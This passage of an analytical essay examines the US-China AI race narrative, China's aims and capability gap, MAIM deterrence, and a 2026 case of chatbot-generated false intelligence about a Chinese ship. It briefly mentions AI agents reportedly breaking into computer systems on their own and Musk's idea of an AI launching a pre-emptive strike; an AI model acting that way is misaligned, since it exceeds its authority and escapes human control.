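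The most direct test is for one side to slow down in a way that the other can check. If the rival then slows as well, fear was probably sustaining the race. If it speeds up, the payoffs look more like the prisoner's dilemma, or like the laggard's sprint in the Leuven model. A very small trial of this took place among companies in September 2026. After Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would do the same, as Alberto reports, and the heads of xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support. Admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, so the response is weak evidence of how the companies would behave with more at stake. By December Amodei had published a sequel. Its proposals include a legal speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, according to Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.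 Such a limit would require a real sacrifice, so the companies' reaction to it would be much more informative than their reaction to the evaluators.

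## Whether China is racing the United States to superintelligence

People who say that China is racing the United States can mean very different things. Some mean only that China competes in AI, which hardly anyone disputes, or that Chinese models are close behind American ones. Others mean that the Chinese state is trying to build AGI or superintelligence. The strongest version adds that Beijing wants superintelligence in order to gain lasting dominance over the world. Commentators often use evidence for the weaker claims to support the stronger ones. For example, they treat a Chinese company's release of an impressive model, which is evidence of ability, as evidence of what the Chinese leadership wants.

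### The argument that the race is an American story

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, concludes that the strongest version of the race story, in which China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance, is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this conclusion with approval.

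*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage in which he calls it plausible that AI development will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. The fiction, in his view, is that China is already racing for that advantage. This thesis is narrower than his title suggests, and whether it is right depends on evidence about China.

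Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, made the case to a wider readership in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, an article for The Wire China. They concede that rivalry between the two countries is inevitable for now, but write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and expect today's methods to fall short of it. China's leaders have not made AGI a national priority, and nothing suggests a Chinese equivalent of the Manhattan Project, the American crash programme that built the atomic bomb. They also point to Chinese work on AI safety, including an association launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The safety work is weaker evidence that China isn't racing than the lack of a crash programme is, since American companies also publish safety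 policies while racing one another.

The claim that people in Washington promote the story of a race to superintelligence is well supported. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the analyst Paul Triolo writes that a winner-takes-all view has "seized Washington". But the US government has not always acted as if it believed the story. Rendall and colleagues observe that it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The government would be unlikely to let its rival buy better chips if it were convinced that coming second meant permanent subjection.

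Americans do most of the talking about a Chinese race to superintelligence, but that doesn't settle whether China is racing. They would also do most of the talking if Beijing had a secret superintelligence programme.

### Chinese policy documents

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, the plan that first alarmed Washington. Its 2030 target shows that China intends to compete in AI and would like to lead. But a country can lead in AI without building superintelligence, and many governments have similar industrial ambitions.

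The AI+ Initiative of 2025, which Transformer describes as the most comprehensive blueprint for China's AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its purpose is to spread AI applications through industry, and its most urgent concerns are the economy and China's demographic problems. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says this continues the Communist Party's long-standing practice of asking what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead.

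According to Transformer, China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, commits the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer reads the cautious phrase as a sign that Beijing has not committed itself to any particular approach. That seems right, but Beijing has not dismissed the goal either, since it appears in the country's main planning document.

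Counting mentions of AGI in Chinese speeches and plans reveals little about intentions, because the usual Chinese term is ambiguous. *Tongyong rengong zhineng* translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and suggests something with uses in many sectors, so "AGI" in an English translation may refer to software for factories and hospitals. But a Chinese executive can also use the term to mean what people in Silicon Valley mean by AGI.

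China's top economic planning body, the National Development and Reform Commission, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet in the state newspaper *People's Daily*. Transformer infers that Chinese policymakers see AI more as a general-purpose technology than as a decisive weapon. The comparison is compatible with strategic ambition, since Britain's early lead in steam power helped it dominate much of the nineteenth century. But it doesn't imply that there is a single moment when the leader wins for good.

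In April 2025 China's leader, Xi Jinping, called on the country to "secure a competitive edge in AI", according to a summary by the state news agency Xinhua. Wong (2025) notes in *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative centred on the US* that Xi did not name the United States. A competitive edge is also much less than lasting dominance, and none of these documents states dominance through superintelligence as an aim.

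All of this is much better evidence of China's aims than of its abilities. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, complains that Americans often mistake the ambitions in Chinese policy documents for achievements (Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). Critics of the race story can also misread these documents if they assume that a published plan contains everything a government wants.

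### Spending and computing power

A state's actions are harder to fake than its plans, and a state that had decided to reach superintelligence first would need to gather an enormous amount of computing power. Transformer finds no concerted move by the Chinese government to centralise computing power. China's AI market looks crowded and competitive instead. The country has more than 1,100 language models, and a price war may keep its AI industry unprofitable until 2030, according to Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea in Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier champions with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers. Having so many developers may help China produce cheap models, but spreading scarce chips among them is an odd way to race for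 superintelligence.

This test is flawed because the American government has not centralised computing power either, yet Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke still describe American companies as racing to AGI. The lack of a national project in China is evidence about the Chinese state, but it doesn't show whether Chinese companies are racing.

Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese start-up Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI. Larger Chinese companies spend far more than Zhipu. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would invest 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in cloud computing and AI over three years. That is still modest beside the hundreds of billions of dollars that Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, says American companies are spending on data centres to create AGI. Chan says Chinese developers compete on efficiency,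 adoption and the use of AI in physical products.

Chan attributes the difference both to constraints on the industry and to Beijing's priorities. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, says that spreading AI through the economy suits a country with strong industry, plenty of data from particular sectors and many mid-level engineers. With fewer advanced chips and less capital, Chinese labs would be unwise to put all their resources into scaling. If she is right, some of China's apparent restraint comes from necessity. The spending figures look the same whether China doesn't want to race to AGI or lacks the means to, and a better supply of chips might show which it is.

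### Evidence that points the other way

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, as Transformer acknowledges. Amadori and colleagues count Alibaba among the companies explicitly aiming for superintelligence. The news report they cite is about AGI, but Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, did describe superintelligence as the ultimate goal in September 2025. The following month, NBC News reported that China was "starting to talk about AI superintelligence". Rendall and colleagues list that article as evidence against their own view. Much of the evidence against the race story dates from 2025, so it may not reflect a more recent change in Chinese thinking. But when Rendall and colleagues looked again in autumn 2026, they still found that China was not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat America to superintelligence.

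It is unclear how much the companies' goals reveal about the state. Beijing can pressure Chinese firms in ways that Washington usually can't pressure American ones, but a chief executive who promises AGI is also addressing investors and potential recruits. Graham Webster, of Stanford University, says that in America achieving AGI is a "heroic narrative" about one lab taking humanity into a new era, and that he doesn't see this in most Chinese discourse. The exceptions are a minority, but they matter because they include people who run the labs that would build AGI.

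Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, argue that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. A Chinese AGI programme built on their theory might look like a robotics programme, and observers watching for giant data centres could miss it.

Amadori and colleagues cite a pledge of 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) by the state-owned Bank of China, and official advice to leading AI figures about foreign travel. The pledge supports the claim that China is competing more than the claim that it is pursuing superintelligence, because the money is for the AI industry at large. A government running a secret project would probably restrict travel, but so might one that only feared poaching or the loss of trade secrets.

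Secrecy limits what outsiders can conclude. Rendall and colleagues see less secrecy in AI than surrounded the nuclear arms race, but this is reassuring only if a hidden programme would leave traces, as the Allied bomb programme did. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he correctly guessed that they were working on a bomb. Chinese labs still publish many of their best models for anyone to download. A state that expected superintelligence to decide the future of the world would have good reason to stop them. But publishing also suits a country that is behind and wants foreign users, so the practice might end if China took the lead.

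A secret project would also need chips, and it would have to take them from public labs that are already short of them. Outsiders might notice if the public labs slowed down, but they would have difficulty telling whether a secret project or American export rules had caused it. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, cites a Reuters report that Zhipu has already delayed releases because it lacks access to advanced chips, a shortage that the export rules explain.

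In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner, the best-known advocate of racing, treated China's entry into the race as a possibility, not as something that had already happened. He wrote of what might happen "if and when the CCP mobilizes in the race to AGI" (quoted in Amadori and colleagues). This worry is more defensible than the story Ó hÉigeartaigh attacks, because a capable state a few months behind might mobilise later. It is a reason to watch China closely and perhaps to protect a lead, but also to avoid the self-fulfilling loop Werner describes, in which Americans provoke the mobilisation they fear.

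The claim that Beijing seeks lasting dominance through superintelligence is the least supported. Beijing could be hiding such an aim, but public evidence does not support the claim. The technology writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, doubts that a lead would bring lasting dominance, as do Arbel and Tokson. He points out that America could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb.

### How far behind China is

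China's AI ability relative to the United States can be measured, yet answers published in 2026 ranged from "nearly level" to "nine months behind". The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that, according to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, which publishes the yearly AI Index, China appears to be erasing the American lead. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* gives figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The other measures below come from Mint and Tom's Hardware.

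| Measured by | Comparison | Gap | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, a research group | GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 6–7 months | Tom's Hardware |
| UK AI Security Institute | Leading Chinese open-weight models and closed frontier models | 4–7 months | NDTV |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models and the frontier | 3–6 months | Tom's Hardware |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Anthropic's model on LiveBench, a set of tests | 81.1 to 83.4 | Mint |
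| Artificial Analysis, November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) and Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) on its index | 47 to 65 | Tom's Hardware |

The last two rows show very different gaps. The Chinese model is about 3 percent behind on LiveBench and about 28 percent behind on the Artificial Analysis index. This is partly because Anthropic released a stronger model between the two comparisons, and Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse. The tests also differ in how well they separate strong models. When two models answer most questions correctly, their scores will be close even if one is clearly better at the hard questions. On LiveBench, DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 of a possible 100 points and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so DeepSeek's lost about 14 percent more.

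A gap in months measures how long ago the leaders reached China's current level. If American progress speeds up, the difference in ability will grow even while the lag stays at six months. Such figures also normally rely on public release dates, so they leave out unreleased models on either side.

The measured gap also depends on the tasks tested. The UK institute's study covered only cyber tasks. Stanford's index has relied in part on Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and its 2025 edition reported a gap of 1.7 percent there. Voters with everyday questions may not notice a difference that would be obvious to someone trying to break into a network.

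Rankings can also mislead because they change quickly. In July 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came first on Arena's coding leaderboard and third on the Artificial Analysis index. By mid-September it was ninth on that index, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models. Samm Sacks, of Johns Hopkins University, told The Korea Times that the gap was "narrow and fragile". Most claims about whether it is growing or shrinking are arguably fragile too. The UK institute had put the lag at six to ten months for most of 2025, so its estimate of four to seven months made the gap appear to be narrowing. One executive told NDTV that there would soon be no gap. By late November, Tom's Hardware reported that the gap might grow to nine months, because the United States had tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American labs had improved their defences against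 distillation.

Qian disputes the view that China will catch up, whatever the benchmarks show, because it has more engineers, electricity and data. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. This sample excludes researchers who never left China, but leading Chinese labs are small (DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025) and pay about an eighth as much as American ones. China generates about twice as much electricity as America, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more power can't make up for missing chips. Labs in both countries begin training on largely the same web pages, only about 1.1 percent of which are in Chinese. A growing share of progress comes from later training on specialised material, and China's trade in that material is at an early stage.

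Her answers concern the period of a possible American slowdown. Over ten or fifteen years, cheap electricity could matter much more, especially if China learns to make better chips.

### Open models and China's best models

Several of these figures describe open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that anyone with suitable hardware can run the models. Mozilla's estimate covers open-weight models in general, and the UK institute's covers those from China. Neither estimate directly measures China's lag, though people often quote both as if they did.

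The open-model lag can overstate or understate China's lag. If a Chinese company had a private model two months behind the American frontier and published another that was six months behind, the open-model lag would be six months, but China's lag would be two. This is plausible because ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has usually kept its strongest models closed. If a company outside China published the world's best open model, the open-model lag would shrink without any progress in China.

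Which figure to use depends on the concern. For criminal use of AI, the relevant figure is the one for open models, because nobody can recall them after release. For national power, the relevant measures are the capability of the best model each state can use, including unpublished ones, and the number of copies it can run. ChinaTalk estimates that the United States has 16 times as much computing power as China, so it could run far more copies even if both countries had identical models.

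### How Chinese commentators describe the race

Chinese writers disagree about whether to describe AI development as a race, and some outlets have to follow an official line. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned English-language newspaper China Daily, reports that Chinese models trail US models by about 3 percent, "the lowest on record", and that a wider group of developers is increasingly matching DeepSeek. State media are evidently willing to publish such comparisons when the gap is narrowing, but taking pride in a narrower gap is different from declaring a race to superintelligence.

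A paper from CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls the race narrative "deeply misleading" and warns that it increases mistrust between the two countries when they most need to cooperate. Tsinghua is a state university, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in persuading the leader that there is no race. The argument may still be sound, and it closely resembles the one American and British critics make.

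Boris Babic and Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong object in Fortune (2026) to zero-sum descriptions of AI. Their examples all come from the American debate and include Amodei's case for export controls and Trump's declaration that America started the AI race and will win it.

Sacks was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. According to Transformer, she heard a Chinese participant complain at a meeting there that the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

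## What people mean when they link AI to a third world war

On 1 September 2017, President Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that AI was the future of mankind. "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world," he said. Three days later, Elon Musk shared an article about the remark on Twitter and added that competition between countries for AI superiority was, in his opinion, the "most likely cause of WW3". *Elon Musk Believes This Will Be the Most Likely Cause* (Gajanan, 2017) also quotes a second post, in which Musk said that an AI might start the war itself if it decided that a pre-emptive strike was the "most probable path to victory".

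Putin's sentence became famous without the rest of his answer. According to The Moscow Times' *After Putin's AI Comments, Elon Musk Imagines World War III* (2017), he also warned of dangers that are hard to predict, said that nobody should have a monopoly, and promised that if Russia led in AI it would share the technology as it shares nuclear technology. That promise offers limited reassurance, since Russia exports reactors but not nuclear weapons. He also said that Russia had to start work at once or end up at the back of the line.

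In Musk's first post, competition between governments causes the war, while in his second an AI causes it, either because a government gave it the authority to strike or because it has escaped control. His remedy at the time was government regulation of AI, which he had called for that July.

A few months earlier, Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, had told CNBC that the first technological revolution caused the First World War, the second caused the Second World War, and a third revolution was now under way.

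This fails as a historical rule. Historians usually date the first industrial revolution, in steam and textiles, to the late eighteenth century, more than a hundred years before 1914. The second, in steel, electricity and chemicals, ran from about 1870 to 1914. No further revolution took place between the two world wars, so Ma's count works only if he dates the first revolution a century later than historians do. Computers, usually counted as the third revolution, have been spreading since the 1950s without a world war.

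Ma's theory contains a better idea, which is that technology can change the balance of power countries expect and make waiting look dangerous, even when it doesn't give them something to fight about. This happened with Germany and Russia in the years before 1914. German generals watched Russia industrialise and build railways towards their border. They expected the Russian army to be too strong for them by about 1917, and some argued for fighting while Germany could still win.

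People who connect AI with a third world war may be making any of four claims, which need different evidence. They may mean that rivalry over AI could lead states to attack each other, or that AI errors could start a war nobody wanted. They may also mean that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war, or that a country should pursue AI as if it were already at war.

### Rivalry and preventive attack

A preventive attack is an attempt to stop a rival before it becomes too strong, and the attacker doesn't have to want conquest. Suppose a government expects to lose *L* if a rival builds superintelligence, and thinks sabotage would cut the chance of that from *s* to *t*. Sabotage is worthwhile if (*s* − *t*)*L* is greater than *C*, the government's expected losses from carrying it out, including from retaliation. Suppose *C* is 4 and sabotage would cut the chance from 10 percent to 5 percent. If *L*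 is 40, the cut is worth 2 and the government holds back. If *L* is 100, the cut is worth 5 and the government strikes, even though it thinks the rival would probably fail without sabotage.

The claim that whoever leads in AI will rule the world implies that *L* is enormous. A national leader who believes this claim has a reason to attack a rival's AI project even if the project may not succeed.

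States sometimes act on this logic. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* traces the 2026 war between the United States and Iran to the American vow that Iran would not get nuclear weapons. Because China and the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons, as Iran could not, an attack on either country's data centres would carry a much larger *C*.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies the same reasoning to AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data. They argue that superintelligence could give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, and that rivals who foresee this will act rather than wait. Their reasoning, which Wildeford summarises in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably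 won’t work*, closely resembles Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead compounds.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think this threat could keep the peace. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the cold-war doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). Any state that sought AI dominance would face covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on its data centres. Since every state can predict this, none would gain by trying. The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* says that policy analysts love a good analogy and that such acronyms are very good at catching attention.

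MAIM is less like mutual assured destruction than its name suggests. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an attack, and an incoming missile is hard to mistake for anything else. Under MAIM, rivals have to act before anyone has attacked, based on an estimate of how advanced a research programme is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states can't observe each other's progress reliably enough for this. A rival may start a needless war if it overestimates the progress, or act too late if it underestimates it.

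*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects later became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile attack, and that this situation would be dangerously unstable. A state that protected its data centres well would therefore make peace more fragile.

*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* goes further and calls the concept "demonstrably false" because it does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player would gain by changing only their own. Taken literally, that claim is too strong, because the mathematician John Nash proved that every game with a finite number of players and choices has at least one equilibrium, provided the players may randomise. But the equilibrium might be one in which a state sometimes gambles on a secret project and its rival sometimes bombs it. The essay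 also argues that uncertainty would lead to miscalculation, and Nash's proof does not refute that.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply published in AI Frontiers, argues that building superintelligence gives states a reason to fight whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, so it is better to direct the impulse towards sabotage into a framework with stabilising measures. This seems right about where the danger comes from, but it doesn't show that rivals could see each other's AI projects well enough to use the framework safely.

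The claim that AI rivalry could cause a war is plausible only if leaders believe that superintelligence would bring lasting dominance and that a rival is close to building it. American chip sales to China are hard to reconcile with those beliefs, and Chinese leaders have shown little public sign of holding them. To support his stronger claim that AI rivalry is the *most likely* cause of a world war, Musk would need to compare it with Taiwan, Ukraine and every other dispute between nuclear powers, which his post did not do.

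### AI as a war effort

In January 2025, about six weeks before *Superintelligence Strategy* came out, Wang's company told President Trump in a full-page Washington Post advertisement that America must win the AI war.

The company behind the advertisement, which sold services to AI developers and to the Pentagon, used "war" figuratively to call for urgency and public money. Yet the paper that Wang then co-wrote argues against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, on the grounds that rivals would notice it and move to stop it. The two positions are compatible if "winning" means leading in ordinary commercial and military AI without trying to monopolise superintelligence, but a newspaper reader would not have guessed that from the advertisement.

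People who want a national AI effort most often compare it to the Manhattan Project, as did the congressional commission that recommended such a programme in 2024. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars and employed well over 100,000 people at its peak. Those who make the comparison are usually thinking of the money, the speed and the government's direction of the work.

The reason for the Manhattan Project gets less attention. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Germany had in fact decided in 1942 not to attempt one on an industrial scale, and by late 1944 an American intelligence mission had learned from captured papers that the German effort was far behind. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left when he learned that Germany was not building a bomb, but almost everyone else stayed. The much-admired project was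 thus partly a race against a rival that had dropped out, and it continued after this was discovered. The fear may not have been foolish in 1942, when nobody in America could know this, but the history suggests that such a programme needs someone whose job is to check whether the race is real, with the power to change course if it isn't.

The comparison became official in November 2025, when Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission and likened its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect government supercomputers and scientific data, and to train AI models that can help researchers form and test hypotheses. It does not call for a weapon or commit the government to building superintelligence. Someone could support the mission as a way to improve public research and still oppose an AI war, but an official in Beijing who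 saw only the comparison could reasonably conclude that the American crash programme had begun.

"War effort" is a proposal, so it can't be true or false in the way a forecast can. Its supporters need to show that coming second would be very bad, that a crash programme would prevent it, and that rivals would not respond by speeding up or attacking. *Superintelligence Strategy* disputes the last claim.

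### Whether AI is as dangerous as nuclear war

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

*Today's AI Threat*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that treating AI like the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack repeats the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous moments of the arms race. It proposes nuclear winter as a better comparison, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, harvests fail, and the harm spreads through connected systems in ways that are hard to predict. Its examples of harm that AI is already causing include disinformation, polarisation and the decay of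 a shared sense of reality.

The critique is partly aimed at a claim the statement did not make. The signatories ranked AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a priority, but dangers can deserve similar attention without working in the same way. The statement also did not mention rivalry between states, so it does not support the idea that AI will cause a world war.

But readers tend to picture nuclear war as missiles, an enemy and a few minutes to decide, so they may expect AI danger to arrive all at once and from abroad. A comparison to nuclear winter would correct both expectations without making the danger seem milder, since the famine could kill more people than the explosions. If a country's attack could ruin its own harvests, it also has reason to hold back even when it would win, much as in the shared-disaster game above. The *Bulletin* article's opening does not draw out this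 political implication.

Whether AI belongs on the same list depends on how likely future AI systems are to cause human extinction. Nuclear weapons already exist, and their effects on cities are well understood. The statement is therefore better described as contested than as false, and evidence about loss of control is far more relevant to it than evidence about armies.

### War by mistake

The best-supported claim is that AI errors in military systems could contribute to a war nobody intended. Machine errors have come close to causing such a war before. In September 1983, Soviet satellites registered sunlight on clouds as American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and reported it as such.

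Soldiers also make such mistakes when they rely on their eyes and radar. Task & Purpose, a military news site, describes how the crew of the American cruiser Gettysburg mistook two friendly jets for anti-ship missiles in December 2024. They shot one down and nearly hit the other with a missile. The fair test of military AI is therefore whether it makes errors more frequent, more convincing or harder to catch in time.

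The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a case where the targeting process missed a note identifying one target as a school. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, says there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He adds that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the work. If he's right, the military has been giving its analysts a much faster tool while running short of people who can check the results.

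That error happened during a war. It is harder to say whether a similar error could start one, and the best available evidence is an incident from the spring of 2026.

### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the American military during the war with Iran. The report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to intercept it.

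An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard official intelligence report, which commanders are used to trusting. This second step may have mattered as much as the first, because it removed signs that might have shown readers the finding was a chatbot's guess.

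Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, found the error and called the operation off. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

The sourcing is decent but anonymous. The Tribune's *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US-China military confrontation* cites four sources who said the military moved towards an operation. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and the other two said aircraft were already in the air. A single source said the intelligence report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". A Defense Department official who spoke to The Daily Beast for *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* declined to discuss specific reports or operations, neither confirming nor denying the story.

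Two weeks later, the philosopher Émile Torres wrote about it in *AI Almost Started World War III with China* (2026), subtitled "It's past time to shut them all down, now." In the text, Torres is more careful than in the headline, writing that a report "partly generated by AI" nearly triggered a war with China. The New Republic had already exaggerated the story. Its article *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* opens by attributing "almost started World War III" to CNN, whose source had said only "a war".

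Torres is right that the intelligence was false, that AI helped produce it, and that American forces were getting ready to board a nuclear-armed state's ship in the middle of another war.

The headline adds a world war. For that to happen, the boarding would have had to go ahead, China would have had to respond with force, the fighting would have had to spread, and other powers would have had to join. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a boarding had a 10 percent chance of leading to shots between the two navies, that those shots had a 10 percent chance of growing into a war, and that such a war had a 50 percent chance of becoming a world war. The chance of a boarding leading to a world war would then be 0.5 percent. "Almost" is the wrong word for a chance that small, though it would still be a horrifying risk to take because of one analyst's shortcut.

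History suggests that the early steps are far from automatic. In 1993 the United States claimed, based on faulty intelligence, that the Chinese freighter Yinhe was taking chemical-weapon ingredients to Iran. Beijing was furious when inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. In 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA picked the wrong building, killing three people. In 2001 an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided, and the Chinese pilot died. None of these incidents led to war. But China's navy is much stronger now, and China consented to the search of the Yinhe, which is very different from armed Americans climbing aboard.

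Torres also leaves out the people involved. The headline presents AI as acting alone. The passage about the ship doesn't mention the analyst who asked the question and passed on the answer, or the officials who caught the mistake, so it doesn't explain how the error got through or what stopped it. Other outlets placed the blame elsewhere. The summary line of the Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification of the cargo to the analyst, and The Daily Beast's headline blames the strategy of the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth.

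Each choice of culprit suggests a remedy, as Entman's account of frames would predict. Blaming the analyst suggests that the military needs better training, blaming Hegseth suggests that it needs different orders, and blaming "AI" suggests shutting it down. Analysts quoted in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*) concluded that China and the US should work together on AI safety. One of them, Shen Yi of Fudan University, suggested mechanisms to stop technical failures from turning into security crises without sharing military models or sensitive data.

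The reported facts best support requiring someone to trace every AI-assisted claim back to its original source. American officials told CNN that different parts of the military use different tools under different safety standards, and that no single set of rules covers how to verify AI-generated information before acting on it. The requirement would have addressed this failure directly, while shutting down the frontier laboratories might not have, because a chatbot much weaker than today's best can misread a cargo list.

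According to Ynetnews, CNN presented the episode as a more immediate danger than AI "going out of control", because people had nearly made a momentous decision based on false information. Torres listed it among incidents in which AI agents broke into computer systems on their own. Both kinds may be alarming, but a misread cargo list is not evidence that AI is escaping human control.

### Four claims and their policies

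| What the speaker means | What would reduce the danger | What could increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry over AI could lead to war | Agreed limits, ways to check them, reassurance | A secret crash programme |
| AI errors could start a war | Rules for checking AI output, more time to decide, hotlines | Pressure to adopt AI faster |
| AI is as dangerous as nuclear war | Safety research, limits on the most capable systems | Less testing, to protect a lead |
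| A country must win the AI war | Money, secrecy and speed | Limits that rivals might ignore |

Some of these policies conflict. A wartime project would hide its progress and fortify its data centres. Under MAIM, rivals need to see that progress and be able to disrupt it without missiles, so secrecy and fortification would make an attack harder to avoid. The war effort also requires speed, which gives officers less time to notice that a report is false. Some policies address one danger but miss the others. Strict rules for checking intelligence reports would do nothing about superintelligence, and a treaty on superintelligence could leave every military chatbot in use.

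This is why the phrase "World War III" is easy to misuse. A listener may accept from the ship incident that AI could start a war, recall that famous scientists have ranked AI with nuclear weapons, and conclude that America had better win the AI race. All of this evidence may be sound, but acting on the conclusion may still raise the risk of the war that worried the listener. The earlier criticism of race talk was that it hides assumptions about incentives. The charge of distortion is stronger here because listeners can use evidence for one claim to support a policy that another claim warns against.

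Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, makes a related complaint in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025). He thinks apocalyptic rhetoric about AGI serves companies and defence contractors and hides the ordinary problems of military AI. He lists excessive faith in automation, miscalculation, long wars that AI fails to win, and officers who depend on AI so much that they stop reading and thinking well. He compares the AGI rhetoric to rhetoric about cyberwar, which exaggerated the threat of catastrophic attack and neglected everyday espionage. He also puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at about zero, and few forecasters would go that far. But his list of ordinary problems doesn't depend on that forecast, and the ship incident, which came to light ten months after he wrote, fits the list well.

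Someone who runs the claims together could answer that they are connected in reality, and there is some truth to this. In January 2026 Hegseth promised to "unleash experimentation" and remove bureaucratic barriers so that America would lead in military AI, and officials justify the hurry partly by the fear of falling behind rivals such as China. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that the technology adds to the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly. "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," one source said. A few months after Hegseth's speech, a hasty report about a Chinese ship nearly led armed Americans to board it. Nobody has shown that this analyst used a chatbot because of Hegseth's strategy, but rivalry could plausibly make accidents more likely in this way. Explaining that connection would make a good argument for slower adoption and stricter checks, but the same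 story framed as "World War III" could just as easily persuade a reader that the Pentagon needs to move faster.

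## Whether talk of machine takeover misleads

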